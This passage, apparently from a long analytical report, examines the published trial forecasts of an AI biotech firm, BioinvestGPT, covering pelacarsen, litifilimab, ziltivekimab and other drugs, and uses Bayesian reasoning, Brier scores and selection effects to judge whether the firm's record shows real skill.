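| 80 nmol/L (roughly the minimum Parish and colleagues thought a new drug would need) | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| 169 nmol/L (pelacarsen in HORIZON) | 14% | 26% | 46% |

The forecast depends on the absolute reduction in Lp(a), so a drug that halves Lp(a) does little for someone whose level was already low. It depends just as much on how quickly the benefit arrives. For HORIZON, which lasted nearly five years, the calculation predicts about 26% fewer events.

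Other published estimates are similar. Geneticists have often expressed the effect of Lp(a) as the reduction needed to match the benefit of lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L, which cuts events by about 22%. An early analysis estimated this reduction at 101.5 mg/dL and a later one at 65.7 mg/dL. The two differ mainly because they attributed different amounts of Lp(a) to each gene variant, according to the review *Lipoprotein(a) in the statin era*. *Considerations for routinely testing for high lipoprotein(a)* reports a third estimate, from a Copenhagen population study, that lowering Lp(a) by 50 mg/dL for five years might cut events by 20%.

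The next table applies these estimates to the reduction of about 80 mg/dL in HORIZON. The last column gives the chance that a trial with HORIZON's number of patients and placebo event rate would show a significant benefit.

| Basis of the forecast | Predicted cut in events | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 101.5 mg/dL matches 1 mmol/L of LDL | 18% | 84% |
| 65.7 mg/dL matches 1 mmol/L of LDL | 26% | 99% |
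| Copenhagen estimate | 30% | Over 99% |
| Parish and colleagues, 15–20% per 100 nmol/L | 24–31% | 98% to over 99% |

Anyone who used these estimates in a virtual trial would have forecast success, but the estimates all lie outside HORIZON's confidence interval. The genetic estimates are for coronary disease, while HORIZON also counted strokes, for which Parish and colleagues expected a smaller benefit. But most participants had already had a heart attack, so strokes are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the estimates and the result.

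A simulation's forecast depends on its causal assumptions. The crucial one here was that lowering Lp(a) in adults with heart disease would help about as quickly as lowering LDL does. A modeller can allow for the chance that such an assumption is wrong. If the model gives a 99% chance of success, but the modeller thinks there is a 25% chance that lowering Lp(a) does nothing within five years, the forecast should be about 75%. Beasley reports only that BioinvestGPT forecast "positive results", so readers can't tell whether the firm made this kind of allowance.

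### The firm's explanation

Bragi Lovetrue, the firm's co-founder, told Beasley that a later analysis showed "we got the mechanism wrong". The model had not accounted for inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein.

Those differences are real, and they come from apo(a). The protein contains repeated segments called kringles. The LPA gene determines how many copies of one type of kringle it has, from one to more than 40, so people make apo(a) in different sizes, called isoforms. Liver cells secrete the larger isoforms less efficiently, so people with many repeats usually have less Lp(a) in their blood. People with small isoforms have levels four to five times as high as people with large ones, according to *Lipoprotein(a) and the atherosclerotic burden*.

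Researchers knew all this long before July 2026. Parish and colleagues measured isoform size in 3,978 trial participants and found that niacin lowered Lp(a) by 50% in the fifth of people with the largest isoforms, but by only 16% in the fifth with the smallest. They warned in 2018 that the same might apply to other drugs. A 2019 review, *Molecular, Population, and Clinical Aspects of Lipoprotein(a)*, already described small isoforms and high Lp(a) levels as independent causes of heart disease. One might expect a firm that simulates bodies from DNA to include a well-known inherited trait in a model of this drug. There may be a technical reason for leaving it out, since common sequencing methods read DNA in short fragments, which makes long runs of near-identical repeats hard to count.

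Isoform size seems less likely to explain the result. Lp(a) fell by 78% on average, but it would have stayed high in many patients if pelacarsen, like niacin, had worked poorly against small isoforms.

Small isoforms might also be more dangerous per particle. High levels usually go with small isoforms, so HORIZON's entry threshold probably selected many people who had them. But removing more than three-quarters of these particles should help more if they are especially dangerous, so adding this effect to the model would have made the forecast more optimistic.

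A better version of the explanation is that geneticists may have blamed the level of Lp(a) for harm caused by the size of its particles. *Treatment and prevention of lipoprotein(a)-mediated cardiovascular disease* notes that the two best-known risk variants go with both higher Lp(a) and smaller particles. If size causes some of the harm, lowering the level would achieve less than geneticists expected. To bring the 26% forecast down to the 10% cut that HORIZON's data still allow, size would have to account for about two-thirds of the apparent effect. It would also have to do harm almost regardless of the number of particles, and nobody has shown how that could happen. The variants that Schachtl-Riess and colleagues studied are also evidence against the idea, because they lie within the repeats and lower the level without changing the number of repeats.

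Beasley gives Lovetrue's explanation in one sentence, and the firm may have a fuller one. The reported explanation points to a real gap in the model, but it doesn't show that filling the gap would have changed the forecast from success to failure.

### What cardiologists think went wrong

Heart specialists have offered several other explanations, some of which fit the data better than others.

Treatment may have come too late. Almudena Castro, a cardiologist in Madrid, argues in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026) that having high Lp(a) from birth is very different from lowering it at 60, when the arteries are already damaged. The trial's investigators also suggest that a few years of lower Lp(a) may not bring the same benefit as a lifetime of it. This would reconcile the genetic evidence with the trial, but only if the benefit arrives very slowly.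 If the 46% lifelong benefit in the first table is right, patients gained at most about a sixth of it during HORIZON. Patients who lower their LDL gain a third to a half of the lifelong benefit in a similar time. Supporters of this explanation need to say why damaged arteries respond to lower LDL but not to lower Lp(a).

The patients may already have been too well treated for pelacarsen to show a benefit. Their median LDL cholesterol was only 64.6 mg/dL, and 77.6% took high-intensity statins. Yet about 12% of the placebo group had an event, so there were many events left to prevent. *Factorial Mendelian Randomization of Lp(a) Lowering, LDL-C Lowering, and Lifestyle Improvements* used genetic data from 385,917 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and also found little sign that low LDL cancels the benefit of low Lp(a). But the study compared inherited differences, not people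 on intensive treatment.

The published results give little support to the idea that only people with higher Lp(a) benefit, since the hazard ratio was 1.00 among patients who started at 90 mg/dL or more. David Maron of Stanford suggested to NPR that the trial should have set a higher entry level.

In the pelacarsen group, 35.1% of patients also stopped treatment early, compared with 18.3% on placebo. If those who stopped pelacarsen did so halfway through on average, the typical Lp(a) reduction over the whole trial would fall from 169 to about 139 nmol/L, and the predicted cut in events would fall from 26% to 22%. Even 22% is far more than the cut seen in the trial.

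Pelacarsen might do some harm that cancels its benefit. To cancel a 26% benefit completely, that harm would have to raise the event rate by more than a third. Patients on pelacarsen had more flu-like and injection-site reactions, and 19 had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, compared with none on placebo. But they had slightly fewer serious adverse events overall, and death rates were almost the same in the two groups.

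Finally, Lp(a) may be only a marker for something else that causes heart disease. This would easily explain the trial result, but not the genetic evidence, unless the LPA variants cause harm by another route.

A slow or late benefit seems the most plausible of these, because it conflicts least with the genetics. The case for it is still weak, because LDL-lowering drugs work well in similar patients.

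### Testing an explanation made after the result

All these explanations, including BioinvestGPT's, came after the result. A modeller could use any of them to make a simulation "predict" that pelacarsen fails, so reproducing the known result is weak evidence that a correction is right.

BioinvestGPT could strengthen its case by publishing the forecast its model makes when only isoform size is added. If the forecast changes from success to failure, the firm should be able to show which equation causes the change and which earlier study supports it. It should also rerun its other forecasts with the corrected model, in case the correction makes an accurate one wrong.

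HORIZON could provide a test if the researchers analysed its results by isoform size. Before seeing that analysis, the firm could predict which patients benefited and by how much. The overall result makes a large benefit in some patients unlikely. If half the patients had 20% fewer events on pelacarsen, the other half would need about 24% more to produce a hazard ratio of 1.02. Campbell reports no differences in any subgroup the researchers had planned to examine, but doesn't say whether isoform size was one of them.

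Trials of rival drugs offer another test. Olpasiran and lepodisiran have lowered Lp(a) by more than 90% in earlier studies, and muvalaplin, a pill, by about 85%. *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)* (Blaha, 2026) reports that the main lepodisiran trial includes people who have not yet had a heart attack or stroke and should finish around March 2029. If lower Lp(a) helps only before the arteries are badly damaged, these people should benefit more than those with established disease. After HORIZON, a firm would earn little credit for forecasting only that lepodisiran will fail, but much more for a correct, dated forecast of the hazard ratio for each isoform size.

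## Litifilimab: a failure forecast in print two months before the result

Beasley's article of 7 October also gave forecasts for unfinished trials, including one that two Phase 3 trials of Biogen's litifilimab in systemic lupus would fail. On 3 December Biogen announced that both had missed their primary endpoint. Since Reuters had printed the forecast, BioinvestGPT couldn't have quietly dropped it if the trials had succeeded. But drugs often fail in lupus, so guessing failure would also have had a good chance of being right.

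### The disease and the drug

In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Systemic lupus can damage the kidneys, heart and joints. It accounts for about 70% of cases and affects an estimated 3.4 million people worldwide, according to *Deucravacitinib Meets Primary End Point in 1 of 2 Phase 3 Lupus* (Steinzor, 2026). Cutaneous lupus causes rashes, sores and scars on the skin, and can occur alone or with the systemic form.

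Litifilimab is an antibody injected under the skin once a month. It binds to BDCA2, a receptor on plasmacytoid dendritic cells. These rare immune cells release large amounts of type I interferon, a signal that normally helps the body fight viruses. In lupus, they also react to the patient's own DNA and RNA, and the extra interferon sustains the inflammation. Litifilimab makes the cells release less interferon. This approach was reasonable because anifrolumab, an approved lupus drug, blocks the receptor for the same interferon.

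### From counting joints to SRI-4

Biogen first tested litifilimab in both forms of lupus in a Phase 2 trial called LILAC. In the systemic part, the drug reduced the number of active joints over 24 weeks compared with placebo (Campbell, 2026, *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE*).

The two Phase 3 trials, TOPAZ-1 and TOPAZ-2, had identical designs and enrolled 549 and 561 patients. Each compared a high and a low dose with placebo. The primary endpoint was the share of patients with an SRI-4 response after 52 weeks. To count as a responder, a patient must meet three conditions:

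- The score on a checklist of lupus symptoms and test results falls by at least 4 points.
- A second scale, which rates each organ system separately, shows no new severe flare and at most one new moderate one.
- The doctor's overall rating of the disease hasn't clearly worsened.

The checklist records most problems only as present or absent. Arthritis in two or more joints adds 4 points, so a patient who goes from twelve inflamed joints to three has improved a lot but still gets the same 4 points. LILAC's joint count was therefore an imperfect guide to how litifilimab would do on SRI-4.

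In both TOPAZ trials, patients on litifilimab did somewhat better than those on placebo, but the differences were not statistically significant. Biogen has released no response rates, but the size of the trials puts a rough upper limit on the differences. If Biogen divided the patients evenly, each group had about 185 people, and a difference of around 10 percentage points would have been significant. A correction for testing two doses would raise that threshold slightly, so the differences were probably smaller than 10 to 12 points.

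Biogen described the results as "numerical trends favoring litifilimab", which is weak evidence that the drug works. If the drug did nothing, the placebo group would still have the lowest response rate of three equal groups one time in three, and this would happen in both trials one time in nine. The results are consistent with a small benefit or none.

### Biogen's objection

Before the results, Biogen's Diana Gallagher warned that an algorithm trained on lupus's few past successes might be biased towards predicting failure. She also told Beasley that Biogen uses "every tool available to us", including AI.

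The result doesn't refute her. She was warning about a bias, and a forecaster biased towards failure will often be right in a disease where most drugs fail. Predicting failure every time would have had mixed success that autumn. A drug from the American company Alumis failed (Wu, 2026, *Alumis’ TYK2 drug fails in key lupus study*), and the antibody obexelimab missed its primary endpoint (2 Minute Medicine, 2026, *Obexelimab misses the primary endpoint in topline phase 2 SunStone lupus results*). Bristol Myers Squibb ran two Phase 3 trials of its pill deucravacitinib with the same primary endpoint, and Steinzor reports that one succeeded and the other failed. Amgen's antibody daxdilimab succeeded in Phase 2 (Waldron, 2026, *Amgen reveals 6-point drop in lupus severity behind phase 2 win*).

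The two TOPAZ trials and AMETHYST, Biogen's successful trial in cutaneous lupus, bring the total to eight results. Someone who always predicted failure would have been right about five of them, or 63%. The list is small and incomplete, so 63% is only a rough estimate of the accuracy BioinvestGPT had to beat.

The correct forecast is therefore only weak evidence that the firm has a skilled model. If an unskilled prediction of failure in lupus is right 63% of the time, an observer who was 20% confident that the model was skilled should now be about 24% confident, by the same calculation as for del-desiran. Counting the two TOPAZ trials as two correct forecasts would exaggerate the evidence. They tested the same drug in the same way, so if one failed, the other probably would too.

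Gallagher's objection may not apply to BioinvestGPT's method. Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026), the Polish version of a Swedish newspaper story, describes the firm's AI as based on the human genome and able to predict trial results without traditional data. A model that uses no past trial results can't learn from them that lupus drugs fail. But the people who build it know that history, and it could influence the values they choose for uncertain parameters. A correct forecast of success in lupus would be better evidence against this bias than another correct forecast of failure.

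Biogen's share price doesn't measure how much the TOPAZ failures alone surprised investors, because Biogen announced the good result in cutaneous lupus at the same time. Analysts had hoped litifilimab would help Biogen grow, according to *Biogen's closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials* (Bell, 2026). The shares fell about 5% on the news, then rose to almost 15% above the previous day's price (*Biogen Stock Jumps to Multiyear High*, International Business Times, 2026).

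### Why patients on placebo improve

Biogen pointed out that more patients responded to placebo in the TOPAZ trials than in LILAC. Lupus patients on placebo can improve for reasons other than believing in a treatment. They usually keep taking their standard medicines, such as antimalarials and steroids, and may take them more regularly because trial staff see them often. Lupus also flares and subsides by itself, and patients tend to enrol when their disease is active, so many would improve over the next year anyway. Doctors may also score borderline patients a little too high at the start so that they qualify, and those patients then seem to improve when they are later scored accurately.

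Differences between clinics can add to the noise. In 2022 Biogen planned to run the TOPAZ trials at 269 sites, so many doctors would have to apply complicated scales in the same way.

As with del-desiran, improvement on placebo doesn't by itself hide a drug's effect. In an earlier Phase 2 trial of deucravacitinib, 34% of placebo patients had an SRI-4 response. Suppose a new drug is tested in groups of 185 patients, and the modeller expects 34% to respond on placebo and 50% on the drug. If 45% respond on placebo instead, the trial's chance of success depends on the response rate in the drug group.

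| Assumption | Placebo response | Drug response | Chance of a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original expectation | 34% | 50% | 88% |
| The drug still adds 16 points | 45% | 61% | 88% |
| The drug still helps 24% of those who wouldn't respond on placebo | 45% | 58% | 74% |
| The drug group does no better than expected | 45% | 50% | 16% |

The third row is perhaps more realistic than the second, because a drug can't add responders among patients who would have responded anyway. Even in that row, the trial would probably succeed. In the last row, the higher placebo response does explain the failure, but the drug's benefit is also only 5 points instead of 16.

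Deucravacitinib's failed trial resembled the last row. Compared with the successful trial, patients on the drug responded about as well, but patients on placebo did better. Biogen hasn't said how its drug groups compared with LILAC's, so nobody outside the company can tell which row fits litifilimab.

LILAC's placebo group may also have done unusually badly by chance. In a group of 50 people with a true response rate of 40%, chance typically shifts the observed rate by about 7 points. A company is more likely to pay for a Phase 3 trial if the placebo group did badly in Phase 2, because that makes the drug look better. Across many drugs, placebo response rates should therefore tend to rise between Phase 2 and Phase 3 even if the patients and their care stay the same. A forecaster who knew this could have lowered their estimate of litifilimab's chances without modelling the immune system.

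### What "suboptimal" could mean

BioinvestGPT's published reason was that litifilimab is "suboptimal" for the patients in these trials, which is vague enough to fit almost any failure. It could mean that the drug lowers interferon too little, that interferon matters less in these patients than Biogen thought, or that standard treatment already works nearly as well as the drug.

These reasons lead to different predictions. One modeller might think litifilimab barely affects the disease and predict a 40% response on the drug and 38% on placebo. Another might expect both groups to do well and predict 55% on the drug and 50% on placebo. Both would forecast failure. If Biogen's full results show 55% and 50%, the first modeller will have forecast the outcome correctly but for the wrong reason.

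Blood tests could help distinguish between the explanations. If litifilimab lowered interferon activity in the TOPAZ trials as much as in LILAC, but patients improved no more than those on placebo, the problem probably lies in a later step of the disease. If the drug worked only in patients with high interferon activity, "suboptimal for this population" would describe the failure well. BioinvestGPT's analysis may include such predictions, but Beasley reports only the one word.

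### The same drug succeeded in skin lupus

AMETHYST tested litifilimab in 455 people with cutaneous lupus for whom antimalarial drugs had failed or caused unacceptable side effects. Its primary endpoint was the share of patients whose skin disease score had improved by at least 70% after 24 weeks. The drug beat placebo with a p-value of 0.0001, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 10,000 trials. The trial also met all its key secondary endpoints.

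That p-value doesn't show how many patients benefited, and Biogen gave no response rates here either. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, a p-value like this would require roughly 24% of patients on litifilimab to respond if 10% responded on placebo, or about 36% if 20% did.

The contrast between the trials is a useful test for a mechanistic model. Plasmacytoid dendritic cells gather in lupus skin lesions, and AMETHYST measured only the skin. Systemic lupus involves many organs and other immune cells, including the B cells that make harmful antibodies. A model might therefore predict that litifilimab would help in skin lupus but not clearly in systemic lupus.

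A forecast of "failure in TOPAZ, success in AMETHYST" would have answered Gallagher's objection better, because nobody could have produced it by predicting failure for every lupus drug. Still, a careful reader could have predicted success in AMETHYST from the announced Phase 2 results, without a simulation. In July 2022 Biogen (2022) announced that litifilimab had significantly reduced skin disease in LILAC, and in March 2026 Biogen (2026) reported a second positive Phase 2 trial. The Lupus Foundation of America's *Biogen Reports Positive Phase 2 Results for Litifilimab* lists the second trial's results on a week-16 measure of skin disease as 14.7% on the drug and 2.9% on placebo.

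Predicted response rates would have been much more informative. Suppose a skilled model can predict the rates on both drug and placebo to within 5 points half the time, and a guesser can do so 15% of the time. A prediction that accurate would raise an observer's belief that the model is skilled from 20% to about 45%, compared with 24% after a correct forecast of failure alone.

Reuters reports no BioinvestGPT forecast for AMETHYST. Beasley mentions only that Biogen was also studying the drug in a different type of lupus. The firm may have made a forecast that Reuters didn't print, but it can't get credit for one unless someone can show that the forecast existed before 3 December.

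### The forecast for Takeda's zasocitinib

BioinvestGPT also predicted that zasocitinib, from the Japanese company Takeda, would fail in Phase 2 trials for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, the two main inflammatory bowel diseases. It called this drug "suboptimal" too. Beasley wrote in October that the results were due before the end of 2026.

Zasocitinib is a daily pill that blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps immune cells respond to several inflammatory signals. Takeda has applied for US approval of the drug for plaque psoriasis, a skin disease. In a direct comparison in psoriasis, it beat Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, which blocks the same enzyme (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

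Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Beasley that he had "immense confidence in this mechanism". He said researchers had used human genetics to identify TYK2 as a target and machine learning to refine the pill's structure. But he didn't think AI was close to making "definitive predictions" about trials.

Plump is right that no current method can predict a trial's result with certainty, but an uncertain forecast can still be useful. A reliable forecast that a drug has a 70% chance of failure could change how much a company spends on it. Plump's confidence in the genetics is also a weaker argument after pelacarsen, which had strong genetic support.

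The biological case for zasocitinib is better. Doctors already treat both bowel diseases with antibodies that block interleukin-23, one of the signals that TYK2 passes on. But Wu notes that TYK2 blockers have struggled outside psoriasis and psoriatic arthritis, a related joint disease. Deucravacitinib's success in one of its two lupus trials has since weakened that pattern a little.

Failure is also the more likely outcome for any Phase 2 programme, so two more correct predictions of failure would again be modest evidence. BioinvestGPT could make them more informative by publishing its reason now. For example, if the predicted reason is that the pill blocks too little of the interleukin-23 signal in the gut, higher doses should work better than lower ones, whereas a higher dose shouldn't help much if the signal matters little in these patients.

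## The firm's other forecasts and what the whole record is worth

One correct forecast is weak evidence that a model works, but a long run would be strong evidence. In July 2026 BioinvestGPT gave Reuters forecasts for four more trials whose results came out by early October. It predicted failure for Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab, a weak benefit for AstraZeneca and Ionis's heart drug Wainua, and success for two vaccines. Beasley counts all four forecasts as correct.

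### Ziltivekimab

Ziltivekimab is an antibody that blocks interleukin-6 (IL-6), a protein that promotes inflammation. Many cardiologists think long-term inflammation in the arteries helps cause heart attacks, in which case blocking IL-6 should prevent some of them. On 31 July Novo Nordisk announced that the drug had missed its main goal in ZEUS, a Phase 3 trial. The trial did not show that the drug prevented heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths in people with hardened arteries or chronic kidney disease (Gardner, 2026, *Novo setback casts doubt on a new way to treat heart disease*).

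Earlier trials had given good reasons to expect success. In 2017 the CANTOS trial found that canakinumab, which blocks an earlier step in the same inflammatory pathway, cut cardiovascular events by 15% at its middle dose. In Phase 2, ziltivekimab had lowered C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, by up to 92%.

Still, even a drug as good as canakinumab could easily have failed. In a trial that records 900 events in two equal groups, the event rate must be about 12% lower in the drug group than in the control group for the result to be significant. If the drug's true effect is a 15% reduction, the trial has only a 68% chance of success. A sensible forecast would have put the chance of success above 50%, but not much higher than that.

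Investors seem to have been hopeful. Osborne's *Cronus onus* reports that Novo's New York shares fell 8.8% that day, to close at $47.08. Shares in several other biotech companies fell too, because the result cast doubt on other heart drugs that target inflammation. BioinvestGPT therefore deserves more credit for this forecast than for predicting another failure in lupus.

Novo is still testing ziltivekimab in people with heart failure and in people who have just had a heart attack. Gardner reports that these two trials and ZEUS together enrolled more than 20,000 people, and that the remaining results should arrive in 2027. Beasley describes what BioinvestGPT forecast as "the first failed trial" for the drug. This could mean that the firm expects the other two to fail, or only that ZEUS reported first.

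### Wainua

Wainua (eplontersen), like pelacarsen, is an antisense oligonucleotide. It reduces the liver's production of transthyretin, a protein that can misfold and build up in the heart until the muscle stiffens. Doctors already used the drug for nerve damage caused by the same protein.

Some benefit in heart disease was likely. Vutrisiran, a rival that also stops the liver from making transthyretin, had cut deaths and cardiovascular events by 28% in a Phase 3 trial reported in 2024. But many patients now take tafamidis, a pill that keeps transthyretin from falling apart and misfolding, so a new drug has less harm to prevent.

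BioinvestGPT predicted "a weak clinical benefit". Beasley counts this as correct but gives no figures for the result, and the wording would have fitted several different outcomes. Here is how it might fare in an invented trial where the smallest significant reduction in events is 14%:

| Reduction in events | Significant? | Is "a weak clinical benefit" correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | Arguably |
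| 8% | No | Yes |
| 16% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | Yes | No |

Only a clear success would have proved the forecast of a "weak benefit" for Wainua wrong. If an informed outsider gave the drug a 35% chance of a large benefit, anyone who predicted a weak one had up to a 65% chance of being right. A predicted range, such as a reduction of 5% to 15%, would have been much easier to check.

### The two vaccines

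Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine treats people who already have the cancer. Moderna sequences a patient's tumour and makes a personalised messenger RNA vaccine to help the immune system recognise the tumour's mutations. Patients receive it after surgery, with Merck's immunotherapy Keytruda.

In a randomised Phase 2 trial with 157 patients, the risk of relapse or death after about three years had been 49% lower with the vaccine than with Keytruda alone (95% confidence interval 9% to 71%). A forecaster could turn this result into a probability by calculating the assurance. If the next trial gives the vaccine to two-thirds of its patients and records 250 relapses or deaths, someone who takes the Phase 2 result at face value would put the chance of success at about 90%. A sceptic who gives equal weight to the Phase 2 result and a prior belief that the vaccine does nothing would still put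 it at about 62%.

Anyone who ignored the earlier trial and looked only at how often cancer drugs succeed in general would have predicted failure. Wong, Siah and Lo found that only about 36% of cancer programmes in Phase 3 led to approval. They put the rate for vaccines against infectious diseases at about 85%, the highest of any group, so Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine was a much easier forecast.

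Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis. Companies usually test a new vaccine against them by comparing the antibody response in the blood with the response to an approved vaccine, rather than waiting for people to fall ill. An early trial can therefore measure almost the same thing as a late one, whereas del-desiran's developers had to guess how the splicing measured in a biopsy would affect a patient's hand. In 2024 Vaxcyte reported that its 31-strain vaccine, presumably the one in the forecast, had met the usual regulatory criteria for every strain at its two higher doses in a trial of about 1,000 adults. A forecaster who knew that result could have predicted success without a simulation.

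### The record so far

Puls Biznesu adds ten forecasts for trials at seven Nordic companies, which BioinvestGPT gave to the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Industri*.

| Drug | Forecast on record by | Prediction | Result public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziltivekimab (ZEUS) | July 2026 | Failure | 31 July 2026 | Correct: missed primary endpoint |
| Pelacarsen (HORIZON) | July 2026 | Success | 4 September 2026 | Wrong: hazard ratio 1.02 |
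| Del-desiran (HARBOR) | July 2026 | "Insignificant" benefit | 8 September 2026 | Correct: missed primary endpoint |
| Wainua | July 2026 | Weak benefit | By 7 October 2026 | Reuters counts it as correct |
| Melanoma vaccine | July 2026 | Success | By 7 October 2026 | Correct |
| Vaxcyte's vaccine | July 2026 | Success | By 7 October 2026 | Correct |
| Litifilimab (TOPAZ-1 and TOPAZ-2) | 7 October 2026 | Failure | 3 December 2026 | Correct: both missed primary endpoint |
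| Zasocitinib (two bowel diseases) | 7 October 2026 | Failure | Pending | – |
| Ten Nordic trials | 4 December 2026 | Various | Pending | – |

If the two litifilimab trials count as one forecast, the firm has six right out of seven.

### Could it be luck?

Someone guessing by coin flip would have an 11% chance of being right on at least five of the first six drugs, because 7 of the 64 possible sequences of right and wrong guesses meet that mark (one with every guess right and six with exactly one wrong). The chance of being right on at least six of seven drugs would be 8 in 128, or 6%.

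These probabilities are small, but they assume that the forecaster guesses by tossing a coin. Anyone who knows how often Phase 3 programmes succeed should do slightly better than that, and anyone who reads the earlier trials should do better still. The table repeats the calculation for such forecasters. The 55% is Citeline's figure for the Phase 3 success rate, and the higher figures are illustrations.

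| Forecaster | Chance of being right each time | At least 5 of 6 | At least 6 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 11% | 6% |
| Always predicts success in Phase 3 | 55% | 16% | 10% |
| Adjusts for the type of drug | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Also reads the earlier trials carefully | 70% | 42% | 33% |
| Has an excellent model | 80% | 66% | 58% |

A careful reader with no simulation would match BioinvestGPT's record about a third of the time, which is too often to rule out.

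However, simple rules would have done worse than BioinvestGPT on these trials. Beasley doesn't say whether Wainua met its primary endpoint, so it isn't counted here. Of the other six drugs, only the two vaccines succeeded. Someone who always predicted success would have got two right, and someone who always predicted failure would have got four. BioinvestGPT, which predicted a mix of successes and failures, got five.

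If the firm's three predictions of success and three of failure were assigned to the six drugs at random, they would match the firm's record 20% of the time. There are 20 ways to choose which three drugs get a prediction of success, and four of them include both vaccines. In this test, the firm gets no credit for guessing how many drugs would fail, but it does get credit for picking the two vaccines, which already looked promising in public data.

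A forecaster who simply followed analysts and investors would be harder to beat. BioinvestGPT shared the general optimism about pelacarsen and was wrong. It also predicted success for the vaccines, which had encouraging earlier results. The firm's forecasts clearly differed from the market's only for del-desiran and ziltivekimab, where investors were hopeful and the firm correctly predicted failure.

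Those two trials are the best evidence in the firm's favour. If investors had correctly put the chances of success at 70% for del-desiran and 60% for ziltivekimab, the chance of both failing would have been only 12% (0.3 × 0.4). But those percentages are guesses, and two disagreements are a very small sample. A sceptic who distrusts any expensive drug whose early trials measured mostly biomarkers might have predicted both results correctly, as well as pelacarsen's.

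### Why probabilities matter

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities they gave and what happened, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. If someone gives a drug a 90% chance of success and it succeeds, the squared gap is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it fails, the squared gap is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

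Two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Boris, predict the outcomes of the same six trials. They get the same five right, but Boris is less sure than Anna about the one they get wrong.

| | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the five correct predictions | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence in the wrong prediction | 90% | 60% |
| Sum of squared gaps | 5 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.86 | 5 × 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.41 |
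| Brier score | 0.143 | 0.068 |

Boris's score is less than half Anna's. A drug company would much rather have his forecasts, because he warned that one of them was uncertain.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Anna believes a drug has a 70% chance and writes 70%, her expected squared gap is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she writes 100% to sound impressive, it rises to 0.30.

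BioinvestGPT's published forecasts are verdicts without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a meaningful Brier score from them. Treating each verdict as 100% certain would give 1/7, or 0.143, but that restates the error rate and may be unfair to the firm. If the firm was 55% confident in its pelacarsen forecast, the mistake was an ordinary miss on a close call, but 99% confidence would suggest that the model badly underestimates the uncertainty in its biology. If the simulation repeats each virtual trial many times, it should already produce a probability, which the firm could publish with little extra work.

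### Who chose the trials?

Beasley says the July analyses covered "several high-profile drug trials" but doesn't say who picked them. If the firm did, it may have chosen trials where it felt confident, and its accuracy on those trials may then be higher than its accuracy on a drug that a customer brings to it.

Beasley mentions the firm's predictions for "a wide range of trials", and Puls Biznesu reports its claim that over 90% of its simulations of well-known drug candidates from large companies were right. The public record is lower, at six out of seven, or 86%. With pelacarsen counted as a miss, the firm would need at least 11 forecasts to get above 90%, so its count must include some that aren't in the table. They could be prospective forecasts that it never publicised, or retrospective tests. Puls Biznesu says scientists are cautious about the firm's claims.

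Selection can also happen without anyone at the firm doing anything wrong. If ten start-ups each sent a journalist six forecasts made by flipping coins, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them got five or more right, and that start-up would be the most likely to end up in the news. Reuters might well have written a different article, or none, if BioinvestGPT had got two out of six right.

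Because the record is so short, the Wainua forecast makes a noticeable difference. Without it, the firm has five out of six right, and coin flips would do at least that well 11% of the time. If a stricter judge marked "weak benefit" as wrong, the firm would have five out of seven, which coin flips would match or beat 23% of the time.

The forecasts may not be independent either. Three of the seven drugs are for the heart, and three (del-desiran, pelacarsen and Wainua) work by reducing the RNA for a particular gene. How well the model handles this kind of drug could affect all three forecasts. If the correctness of any two forecasts has a correlation of just 0.2, the seven provide about as much evidence of the model's accuracy as three independent ones (7 / (1 + 6 × 0.2) ≈ 3.2).

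However, BioinvestGPT gave its forecasts to a news agency before the results came out, which many companies with a prediction model never do. This rules out data leakage, and it meant the firm couldn't withdraw its pelacarsen forecast afterwards. Reuters also published the miss. For these reasons, the seven forecasts are more informative than a much longer list of retrospective successes.

The firm could easily fix the remaining problems by posting a numbered list of every forecast it makes, each with a probability and a rule for deciding whether it was right. If it wants to keep the forecasts private for customers, it could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the results arrive, the firm would release the file and anyone could check that it matches the hash. The hash has to cover the whole list, because a firm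 that published a separate hash for each forecast could still reveal only the ones that turned out right.

### How many forecasts would be enough?

Six correct forecasts out of seven is an accuracy of 86%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to over 99%. Seven forecasts are too few to tell whether the model is excellent or is mediocre and got lucky.

A more useful comparison is between a model that is right 80% of the time and an informed guesser who is right 60% of the time. A correct forecast is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 times as likely from the model as from the guesser, and a wrong one is half as likely (0.2 / 0.4), so one mistake outweighs two correct forecasts. A record of six correct forecasts and one wrong one is 1.33⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as likely from the model. An observer who started with 20% confidence that BioinvestGPT had such a model should now be about 41% confident.

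That is a worthwhile increase. Someone who thinks the failures of del-desiran and ziltivekimab were especially hard to foresee could reasonably make it larger, and someone who suspects that the firm picked easy trials could make it smaller.

It would take about 36 independent forecasts, with a pass mark of 27 correct, to tell the informed guesser from the better model reliably. The guesser would pass by luck only about 4% of the time, while the model would pass 83% of the time. Telling a model that is right 80% of the time from a reader who is right 70% of the time would take well over a hundred forecasts.

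BioinvestGPT has seven results. If zasocitinib counts as one forecast, it and the ten Nordic trials would bring the total to 18, halfway to 36.

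## QuantHealth: patients simulated from health records, and the case for cancelling trials

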